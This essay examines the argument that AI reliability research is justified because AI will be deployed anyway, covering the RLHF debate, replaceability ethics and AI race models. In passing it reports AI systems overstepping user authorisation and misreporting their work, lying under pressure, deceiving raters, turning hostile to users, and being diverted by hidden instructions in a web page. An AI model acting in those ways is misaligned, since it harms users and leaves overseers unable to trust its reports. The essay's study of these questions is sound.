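# Making AI Reliable Because It Will Be Deployed Anyway: The Argument and the Evidence

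## The argument and what it assumes

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm. Much of it is reliability work, which makes systems fail less often, chiefly by making them more honest and more robust. For example, researchers might teach a bookkeeping assistant to flag an invoice it cannot read instead of guessing the amount. This also makes the assistant easier to sell. Critics within the field worry that more usable systems will be deployed sooner and more widely, before their remaining dangers are fixed. The usual reply is that companies will deploy powerful systems whether or not they are reliable. If so, holding back reliability work would not delay deployment, and the deployed systems would be worse.

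A decision at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows why the choice is real. In September 2026 the company decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised and did not report well enough to them on its own work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A researcher who fixed both faults would have made the model less harmful on each task, but would also have removed the company's stated reason for withholding it.

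Neither side disputes that reliability helps sales. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that commercial deployment has grown greatly "as a result". They add that unreliability still hampers the use of AI agents (systems that act on their own, for instance by running software) in many settings. The systems also became more capable over the same months, so it is harder to say how much of the growth reliability explains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents the link as a benefit because trustworthy, reliable and secure systems give people the confidence to adopt AI, while critics see that effect as the problem.

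### What the terms cover

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take their definition of reliability from engineering. A system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions, and if there is evidence that it does. One of their examples of failure is an airline's chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. On their account, a chatbot that detected that it lacked the information and passed the question to a member of staff would count as reliable, even though it had not answered the question. Reliability is therefore different from capability, and does not seem to come automatically with it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved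 greatly but reliability improved only slightly. If the two had risen together, a researcher who declined to do reliability work would have changed very little.

Honesty here means that a system reports accurately what it knows, how sure it is and what it has done. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy by asking a model about the same fact twice. They first ask neutrally (what was the US poverty rate in 2020?) to establish what the model treats as true, then ask again in a setting that gives it a reason to misstate the figure. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, they count it as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but honest. Among the models they tested, all of them now old, those trained with more computing power were more accurate and, if anything, less honest. The test leaves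 out lies of omission. The wider definition of honesty given above matters for agents because users often have only the agent's own report of what it did.

Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended when inputs are unusual, conditions change or someone attacks it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who types "end my plan" where the designers expected "cancel my subscription". Their measure leaves out deliberate attacks, but the broader meaning includes them, such as a web page with hidden instructions that divert a shopping agent from its user's order.

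Deployment is putting a system to use, and it has stages that companies can take separately:

- **Internal use:** the developer's own engineers write code with the model.
- **Selected customers:** a bank or a hospital gets access under contract.
- **General release:** anyone with an account can use the model.
- **Published weights:** the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it, and no one can recall the copies. Such a system is an open-weight model.

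Whether a company would have deployed a model anyway depends on the stage of deployment, because a company can hold a model at one stage while using it at another. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, on separate decisions to pause the general release of new frontier models and to delay full internal deployment of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had continued to release other models in recent months. An unreleased model can still do damage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a debate at both companies over reserving future models for internal use, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's objection: "Keeping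 a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems early and in steps, so that faults show up in use while the stakes are still low, as a city might try a new type of bus on one quiet route before buying a fleet. Competitive pressure is the incentive to release sooner or with less care because rivals may gain from a delay. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes the view that market forces will likely push AI firms to release models even when the firms expect outsized harm.

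### The four premises

Amodei defends a version of the reply as the reason for his company's existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that where many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he does want it to go more slowly. He also runs a company that sells the product, which is a reason to look at the steps of the argument one at a time. There are four:

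1. Developers will deploy the system, or one like it, at about the same time with or without the work. This is the inevitability premise.
2. The work lowers the harm done per use.
3. Use, stakes and autonomy do not grow enough to cancel the gain. (Autonomy is how much an agent does, and with what permissions, before a person checks or approves it.)
4. What spreads to other developers does more good than harm.

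The inevitability premise is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so no single launch can settle it. When a company releases a model with known faults, those faults did not stop the release, but they may have delayed it by three months. Better evidence comes from the history of technologies that people did hold back, records of which launches went ahead and which did not, and models of how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often. This supports the idea that falling behind makes developers take more risks, but it is little evidence of how strong the effect is in a real company. Wei Dai (2025) argues against the premise in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He holds that company leaders and officials are unlikely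 to allow a release while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving the visible problems brings the release forward. Several commenters doubted that leaders are so careful.

The claim that AI will be deployed anyway is easy to confuse with the claim that somebody else would have done the research. Paul Christiano relies partly on the second claim in defending his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. That claim could be true of a technique even if the release of a particular product was in doubt.

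The second premise, that reliability work lowers harm per use, needs evidence, because a technique can reduce errors on a benchmark without reducing them in a hospital, or remove frequent small errors and leave the serious ones. The relevant evidence is a comparison of failures in actual use before and after the work, with a count of uses. Pan and colleagues complain that reports of AI incidents usually lack that count, so nobody can turn them into rates. They add that evidence gathered on one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

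The third premise is about people more than machines. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, which researchers call risk compensation. Similarly, a manager who has stopped finding mistakes in an assistant's drafts may stop reading them, and may then let the assistant send them. Bengio and colleagues note that failures of agents can do greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene, so added autonomy can make each failure worse even as failures become rarer. Experiments on users and observation of deployed agents provide direct evidence about this premise. Public health has a longer record, since harm reduction (making a risky practice less harmful for those who will continue it) has faced the same objection for decades.

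The fourth premise concerns other developers' systems. Amodei counts on other companies adopting safety techniques once they are published. But a careless developer can use a published technique to make an unsaleable model saleable, and criminals also prefer reliable tools. Audits of other developers' models can show which techniques they adopted, and whether they adopted safeguards as well as the techniques that made their models more useful.

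### When the gain cancels out

How much growth in use would undo the benefit? A simple formula gives a feel for it. The formula is an illustration and its numbers are invented; they estimate nothing about any real system. Let expected harm be

H = d × N × (pL + r)

where d is the chance that the developer deploys the system, N the number of uses if it does, p the failure rate, L the loss per failure, and r the harm per use from faults that the work does not touch. In a car with new brakes, r would include the exhaust. The product pL is the ordinary way of measuring risk, as probability times severity, and Rabanser and colleagues build their own safety score on it.

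Write 0 for the world without the reliability work and 1 for the world with it. The work lowers expected harm as long as

d₁N₁(p₁L₁ + r₁) < d₀N₀(p₀L₀ + r₀)

and it breaks even where the two sides are equal. The cases below all assume a million uses and r = $0.10.

| Case | d | p | L | Harm per use | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system, certain to ship | 1 | 5% | $10 | $0.60 | $600,000 |
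| Reliable system | 1 | 1% | $10 | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| Reliable system, larger tasks | 1 | 1% | $50 | $0.60 | $600,000 |
| Unreliable system, even chance of shipping | 0.5 | 5% | $10 | $0.60 | $300,000 |

If the unreliable system was certain to ship, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% reduces H from $600,000 to $200,000. Use could then triple before the gain is lost, or grow fivefold if r were zero. But if users notice the improvement and entrust the system with larger tasks, so that each failure costs $50, H returns to $600,000 with no increase in use.

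The argument is weaker if the unreliable system might not have been deployed anyway. If its chance of deployment was only 50%, the baseline harm falls to $300,000, and use can grow to only 1.5 times its original level before the gain disappears. At a chance of one in three, there is no gain even if use stays the same, since a third of $600,000 is the $200,000 that the reliable system causes. The same factor can represent delay. A fault that keeps a system off the market for half the year has about the same effect on that year's harm as d = 0.5. The argument can therefore hold even if deployment isn't certain, but how likely deployment must be depends on how large the improvement is and how people respond to it.

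The result also depends on r, which may be the value the researcher knows least about. If r is $1.00 instead of $0.10, the same improvement reduces harm per use from $1.50 to $1.10, and use can grow by only about 36% before the benefit disappears. A critic who believes that most of the danger comes from faults nobody can yet repair is in effect assuming a large r, and can accept the rest of the calculation.

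H leaves out the benefits of use, which would also triple if use tripled. It covers only one developer's system, so the fourth premise would need a similar term for every other developer that adopts the technique.

A more serious limit is that H is an average, which reveals little about rare, irreversible harm. A 5% chance of losing $10 costs an average of fifty cents per use, and so does a one-in-100-million chance of losing $50 million. Over a million uses, the first system produces a steady run of small complaints from which its developer can learn, while the second has a 99% chance of producing none. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still look fine on average. For the gravest case, in which people permanently lose control of an AI system, L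 has no sensible dollar value, and Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood, p, varies greatly.

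## What researchers have argued for and against it

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and in 2023 he published a defence of that work. In RLHF, one model learns to predict how people would rate another model's outputs, and the developer uses those predictions to train the other model. Christiano intended the technique as a first step. He expected that more ambitious ways of supervising AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, would need the same machinery, and most researchers he talked to thought that learning from costly human judgements was impractical. But RLHF also made chatbots more useful, and some people in the safety field concluded that he had helped to speed up the technology he was worried about.

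His answer combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is that other people would have done the work, because companies had good reason to develop RLHF themselves once it mattered more to revenue. Before then, they could get most of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that safety researchers add little to total progress because they are few, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and each additional researcher in a crowded field adds less than the last. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation, which is a large concession because RLHF is itself a particular case.

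Long after publishing, he added a footnote of estimates that he called wild guesses. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought that even a week would not have done major harm, partly because so little work on reducing the risks was going on in 2018 that a week's delay would have added very little to it.

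### What ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, thought the harm was far greater. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he said RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He guessed that the launch was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the same soon. More than a year had passed since GPT-3, and the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI.

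Christiano answered that the interface and the public's surprise mattered more. OpenAI had built earlier models for software developers, and now anyone could open a web page and type a question. Most people hadn't noticed how far the models had come since GPT-3, so they found out all at once. He expected they would have found out by GPT-4's release at the latest. He also pointed to two models OpenAI offered to developers, one tuned by imitation and the other by RLHF, and said head-to-head comparisons had found real but modest differences between them.

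The two men then worked through the numbers and ended up closer than they began. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment. Both estimates are for the whole launch. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the launch's effect, so his figure for the technique would be at least four to eight weeks, and the figure for Christiano's own part in the technique would be smaller. These estimates are not based on measurement, but the difference between a few days and a couple of months is much smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests.

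Habryka worried more about how many companies had joined the race than about the weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing laboratories, and thought AI would be harder to regulate with both committed to it. Another participant expected it to be easier to regulate, since big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

In early 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that turned hostile to some of its users. Habryka accepted an outside guess that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and he concluded that the next best method had left the company with an unsellable product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since older models tuned by imitation did not share some of its faults. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence either way. One commenter suggested that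 RLHF is only slightly better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies base release decisions largely on the bad ones. If that is right, the comparisons Christiano cited would understate how much a reliability technique helps companies release a product.

### If others would have done it anyway

Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF had argued that the work would probably not happen without them, while Christiano held that somebody would have done it eventually. Another commenter argued that the safety researchers caused neither the harm nor the good of RLHF if companies would have developed it without them, and are answerable for both if not. The commenter thought the harm was greater. Christiano replied that most research on any subject has its effect by making things happen sooner or differently. By the commenter's reasoning,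 he said, nobody who scaled up language models had any effect on AI either.

A line of arithmetic shows how far the dilemma reaches. Suppose that a technique brings benefits b and costs c in each month of its use, and that early work brings it forward by t months. The work's net effect is then

t × (b − c)

If rivals were close behind, t is small, and the benefit and the harm shrink together. Being replaceable can therefore make a harm much smaller but can't turn it into a benefit. To escape the dilemma, a defender has to show that the early work changed the balance between b and c, or that its benefits arrived before its harms.

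Christiano defends the timing of his team's work on RLHF by arguing that they did it before it mattered commercially. In a hypothetical case, a safety team develops a technique in 2017 that companies would otherwise have developed in 2022, and the team's work leads companies to start using it in 2021. Safety researchers then have the technique five years earlier than they would have, while companies have it only one year earlier. This helps safety only if researchers make use of the extra years. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models that turned out to be about a hundred times too small. He thought the strongest argument against his work having had much impact was that researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied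 methods that suited small models.

Christiano argued that without RLHF, companies would have used cruder fixes that gave them less control over what a model is rewarded for, so early work pushed the industry towards a cleaner method. That effect lasts even after rivals would have caught up. But some of his critics believe that a model trained to win approval is more dangerous than one trained to imitate. If they are right, the early work spread the worse method. Christiano thought they were probably wrong when the two models are equally useful, but called the question complicated.

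Who does the work can also matter. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a doctor, Sophie, who would save ten lives a week in a charity job. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one more life a week by taking the job. Likewise, an engineer at a petrochemical company makes the climate worse only if the company emits more with her than with her replacement. On this reasoning, a safety researcher who develops RLHF should be compared with whoever would have developed it otherwise, and might do better by studying the technique's failures as well as its uses.

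The formula fits jobs better than discoveries. A popular post has many applicants, so the replacement starts at about the same time and does much the same work. With a research idea, no one can see who would discover it next, or whether that would take a month or three years. It is also not always clear who counts as somebody else. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have stayed away if other safety researchers had argued against the work. Other members of a group can be ready to replace one researcher even when nobody outside the group would do the work if they all declined.

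### Glover's weapons scientist

Philosophers were examining the excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover's paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

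Glover asks whether a person who judges actions by their results can reject this argument. He first considers a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Their consciences trouble them, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total. Christiano's few days can be added up in the same way. If each of his hundred leading accelerators had brought powerful AI forward by three days, together they would have brought it forward by most of a year.

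The scientist's own excuse is harder to answer, because his refusal would leave the weapons research unchanged. Glover looks for an answer in side effects. If the scientist refuses, he could do something useful instead, whereas the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Accepting would make the field more respectable to colleagues who trust his judgement, and refusing on principle would discredit it a little. If he took the job while campaigning against such jobs, people would think him a hypocrite. If he took it intending to work as slowly as he dared, the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life. One more refusal may also help start a spiral in which refusals encourage further refusals, as when savers sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are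 less".

Still, Glover does not think side effects are always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might cause none worth mentioning, and in that case Glover accepts the excuse that the work would be done anyway. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in evil even if it will happen regardless. The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended something close to this view with a story in which soldiers offer to free nineteen prisoners if a traveller shoots a twentieth. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller should accept, because a person's integrity depends on what he himself does. To Glover, a traveller who refused for the sake of his integrity would be sacrificing nineteen lives to keep his own hands clean.

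Others are less willing to accept the excuse. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* discusses Tony Blair's 2002 defence of British arms sales, that if Britain stopped, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", and argues that even theories concerned only with consequences cannot justify an argument of that form. Another objection concerns fairness. Glover thinks it unfair to stop pushing a car, because the others must then push harder, but sees nothing unfair in staying at home on election day when one's party is sure to win. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, replies that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong not to do one's part even if nobody else is worse off. In *The Difference We Make*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) say that a person's reason to act on climate change seems to depend on what others do,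 since a joint effort to cut emissions would achieve a good deal and a lone effort would only burden the person making it. Habryka's remark about Schulman has the same structure, since an agreement among most researchers to abstain might change something even though one researcher abstaining alone may not.

The comparison with weapons has a limit. Glover's scientist needs the excuse because he admits that the world would be better if nobody did his kind of work. A researcher who makes a medical chatbot less likely to invent a dosage doesn't admit this about her own work. She needs the excuse only if her critics have shown that the extra deployment does more harm than the invented dosages would have done.

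### Would a delay have helped?

Christiano also doubted that avoiding RLHF would gain much, even if it slowed progress for a while. Without RLHF, models stay awkward to use and people underestimate what the models can do, which is one form of what the field calls an overhang. When people discover their mistake, they rush to invest, and change comes more abruptly than it otherwise would have. Christiano would similarly rather that the first training runs able to produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because an industry that is spending little has more room to speed up suddenly.

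The argument depends on when useful safety research gets done. Christiano expects the great majority of it to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, because realistic forms of the failures, such as a model learning to deceive the people rating it, appear only in such systems. If so, years of delay at the beginning help little compared with an unhurried final stage. One commenter objected that advanced systems will help reckless developers as well as careful ones, and that the more advanced a system was, the less he would trust its help. He thought it would be better for everyone to agree not to rush when the time came. Christiano claimed only that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of delay.

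ChatGPT's release supports the claim that gaps between what AI can do and what the public thinks it can do close suddenly. By Christiano's account, the public had lost track of what language models could do, ChatGPT corrected the mistake within weeks because it was convenient to use, and money followed. It is much harder to say whether a later correction would have been worse, since that depends on what safety researchers would have done with the extra time.

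He also objected more generally that slowing AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. The tactic might keep taxes down, but people would suffer more from the taxes they did pay. The analogy assumes that new taxes will come anyway. The tactic would look much better if it could prevent them altogether, and most of the disagreement about reliability work is about whether leaving AI unreliable could similarly prevent its deployment.

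### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, argued in November 2025 that solving some safety problems can leave less time to find others. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Leaders who would hold a system back over a legible problem may well release one with illegible problems, because they don't see a reason to wait. Dai concludes that solving the legible problem removes the obstacle to release without fixing the illegible ones, and so shortens the time available to find them.

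Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. It may even be a better use of a researcher's time, since companies are unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem they don't recognise. Work on an obscure fault can also start out useful and become harmful. Once leaders understand the fault, further progress on it hastens release, which is dangerous if other obscure faults remain. Dai acknowledges Christiano's main counterargument, that researchers may have to solve visible problems to learn how to solve hidden ones, but would ask whether there are less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

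Some readers distrusted the form of the argument. One objected that, under this argument, people should leave a real fault unfixed because others will respond badly to the repair. Dai answered that the usual case against speeding up AI has much the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early.

The more damaging reply was that leaders would deploy anyway. One commenter thought competitive pressure would push companies to go ahead even if researchers plainly showed a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another recalled that before Microsoft released Sydney, people had been sure nobody would connect a powerful AI to the open internet. A third argued that going ahead might even be right, because a careful developer that stops leaves development to others.

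All of these people could agree about what reliability research does to a system and still disagree about whether to do it, because they hold different views of the inevitability premise. Let v be the harm to expect from the visible problem if the company deploys the system, w the harm from the hidden ones, and q the chance that leaders deploy while the visible problem is unsolved. Without the research the expected harm is q(v + w). With it, the company deploys for certain and the harm is w. The research helps when

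q > w / (v + w)

The research does good only if the chance of deployment anyway (q) is greater than the hidden problems' share of the total danger (w). If hidden problems make up 80% of the danger, for example, leaders must be more than 80% likely to deploy regardless. The commenters who think q is close to 1 will favour the research almost whatever they believe about hidden problems. Dai thinks q is low and w is large, so he reaches the opposite conclusion. The formula makes his case look stronger in one respect, because it assumes that a blocked system never does harm. If the system is only delayed, the benefit of blocking it depends on whether anybody uses the delay to look for the hidden problems.

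Leaders do sometimes delay a release because of a visible fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did with a model in November 2026, so q is not always 1. Dai's argument also doesn't require leaders to be especially careful. A company's leaders bear only part of the cost of a disaster, so they may set their limit on acceptable risk too high. Suppose they will accept a 5% chance of catastrophe where the public would accept 0.1%. Research that lowers the chance from 8% to 4% would make the system twice as safe, but it would also lead them to release it.

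Acting on the premise may also make it more likely to be true. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, explained in a 2023 talk that he chooses projects by imagining a laboratory about to deploy a very powerful system, with less careful rivals close behind, and asking what research done now would improve the laboratory's plans. A commenter on Dai's argument worried that when researchers think this way, preparing to make a certain kind of AI safe because it is coming anyway, they encourage everyone else to expect it and make it more likely to be built. If so, q depends partly on how many talented people already believe it is high.

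### Who uses the work, and who copies it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks it is a mistake to look for research that is good in itself, because the safety of a technical advance always depends on who receives it. An obedient or truthful model can help its user build a dangerous AI. Tools for inspecting a model's inner workings help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. He believes that safety advances almost always speed up AI development, since a company can ship products sooner with any method that makes a model do what people want. But he doesn't think speed is always bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public quickly, because it helped people come to terms with what was happening.

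Critch asks researchers to work out who will use their results, and for what. One reader objected that some technical work is good almost regardless of who uses it, such as public demonstrations that a model's safeguards are easy to remove. Another pointed out that these demonstrations do good because they are public, and that the same results would just help a secretive company remove safeguards if it alone had them. This reply seems to favour Critch. A better objection is that somebody who fears accidents much more than misuse can reasonably expect obedience research to do good on average, without forecasting in detail who will use it. Critch also admits that he has no general method for making such forecasts, and another reader doubted that good social models exist for any technology, even in hindsight. Critch's argument is more useful for small decisions, such as whether to publish a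 method or give it to a single employer, than for judging a whole field.

Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017, persuaded him to run the first experiments with feedback from real people instead of a simulation. Amodei argues that one company's safety work can spread to its competitors, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top" and restates in his November 2026 essay. In his account, a company builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, which other companies can then adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices to recruit. Its public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He adds that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

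He describes recruitment in the most detail. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports sometimes seeing similar effects with customers and the press.

This argument differs from the plain claim that AI will be deployed anyway. Amodei accepts that several companies will build powerful systems, but he thinks that one company can change how the others do it. If that works for testing and safeguards, it could also work for holding a model back, and deployment would then be less inevitable than the plain claim assumes. This influence should be strongest for practices that outsiders can see. Customers quickly notice whether an assistant makes things up, so competition could spread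 reliability while doing little about the dangers that worry Dai, which customers don't encounter.

The essay offers little evidence for so large a claim. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, and a rival might have adopted the same practice because of a new law or an embarrassing incident. Finding out how much of Anthropic's published work other developers adopted would require examining their models and policies. Amodei acknowledges the main difficulty with the race to the top, which is that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension but that its record still supports the strategy. Habryka complained that ChatGPT's success drew less careful companies into the race, and a popular product from a safety-minded leader could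 have the same effect.

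## Formal models of competition and a laboratory race

The claim that companies will deploy AI anyway rests largely on competitive pressure. Formal models make that reasoning explicit enough to check. They also help with the harder question of whether competing developers keep the safety that a new reliability technique offers or trade it for speed.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

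A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity is µ, the importance of skill. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small a team can overtake more skilful rivals by dropping its precautions.

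The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
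- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en), and a risk of disaster of 1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

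Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting precautions to overtake. Putting µ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

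| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

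The model assumes that some team always wins and switches its AI on, so it can't support the premise that deployment is inevitable. In the model, no team can decline to build, and no government or customer can refuse the result. It does explain how rivalry could make the winner careless once deployment is certain.

### When safety gets cheaper

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) defines a "safety tax" as the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Much reliability work aims to lower that cost. Armstrong and colleagues left safety research out of their race model, but it is easy to add, and its effect depends on what the resulting technique does. Without it, the risk was 50% for two teams with full enmity, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities.

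Suppose a technique halves the time precautions take, such as an automated test that does a month of checking in two weeks. Full safety now slows a team half as much, so its score is c − s/2. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/2, so the gain is εs/2, while the loss is still ε/2. Since s can't exceed 1, the gain never exceeds the loss. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the risk falls from 50% to zero.

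Suppose instead that the technique halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution, so that even a team that takes no precautions avoids disaster half the time. A team that cuts safety by ε now loses only ε/4 and gains at least ε/2, because the AI works at least half the time. Each team therefore keeps cutting until it has no precautions left, and the risk of disaster is then 50%, the same as before the discovery.

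Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this kind of response in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive web app and explains it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. The model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system of any given performance is safer than before. But the company can move along the new curve to a more capable and riskier system, and it has a reason to do so if its rivals do.

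This is risk compensation by developers. According to Modeling Cooperation, people take more risks when they use seat belts or bicycle helmets, but this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition between developers can increase risk-taking enough to cancel all of it.

Developers spend the savings from cheaper safety on performance when they are competing on performance and can still afford more of it. At some level, which the group calls the performance boundary, further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A company already at the boundary cannot put the savings into performance, so any improvement in safety lowers the risk. A company well below it may spend the savings from small safety improvements on performance, and total safety begins to rise only when safety has become cheap enough for the company to reach the boundary.

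This implies, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety, because careless companies are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Moderately careful companies have held some performance back, and a small safety improvement gives them a reason to use it. This result assumes that the safety technique doesn't itself extend what companies can build. RLHF doesn't fit that assumption well, since it also made chatbots more useful. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges this and expects some risk compensation in such cases, though less than among companies far from their performance limit.

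In a few versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest picks its winner by a particular formula, so the group thinks it is very unlikely in practice. A safety improvement can also raise risk in the two-team race. With µ = 2, both teams take full precautions without a new technique. If a technique halves the danger of carelessness, they abandon their precautions and the risk rises from zero to 50%.

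### A limit on risk or a limit on cost

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the same effect without any rivals. A developer will accept at most a 2% risk of a serious accident. Its system has a capability of 10, and each unit of capability adds 0.2% of risk, so it is at its limit. Researchers then find a technique that halves the risk per unit to 0.1%. The risk falls to 1% if the developer releases the same system, but if it releases the most capable system its limit allows, that system has a capability of 20 and the risk is still 2%.

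The outcome between those two results depends on how capable a system the developer can build. If its best system has a capability of 15, the risk is 1.5%. If it can't get beyond 10, the whole benefit remains, as at the performance boundary. The total harm might also grow while the risk stays at 2%, since an accident with a system twice as capable could do more damage. In the break-even formula, that would be a larger loss per failure.

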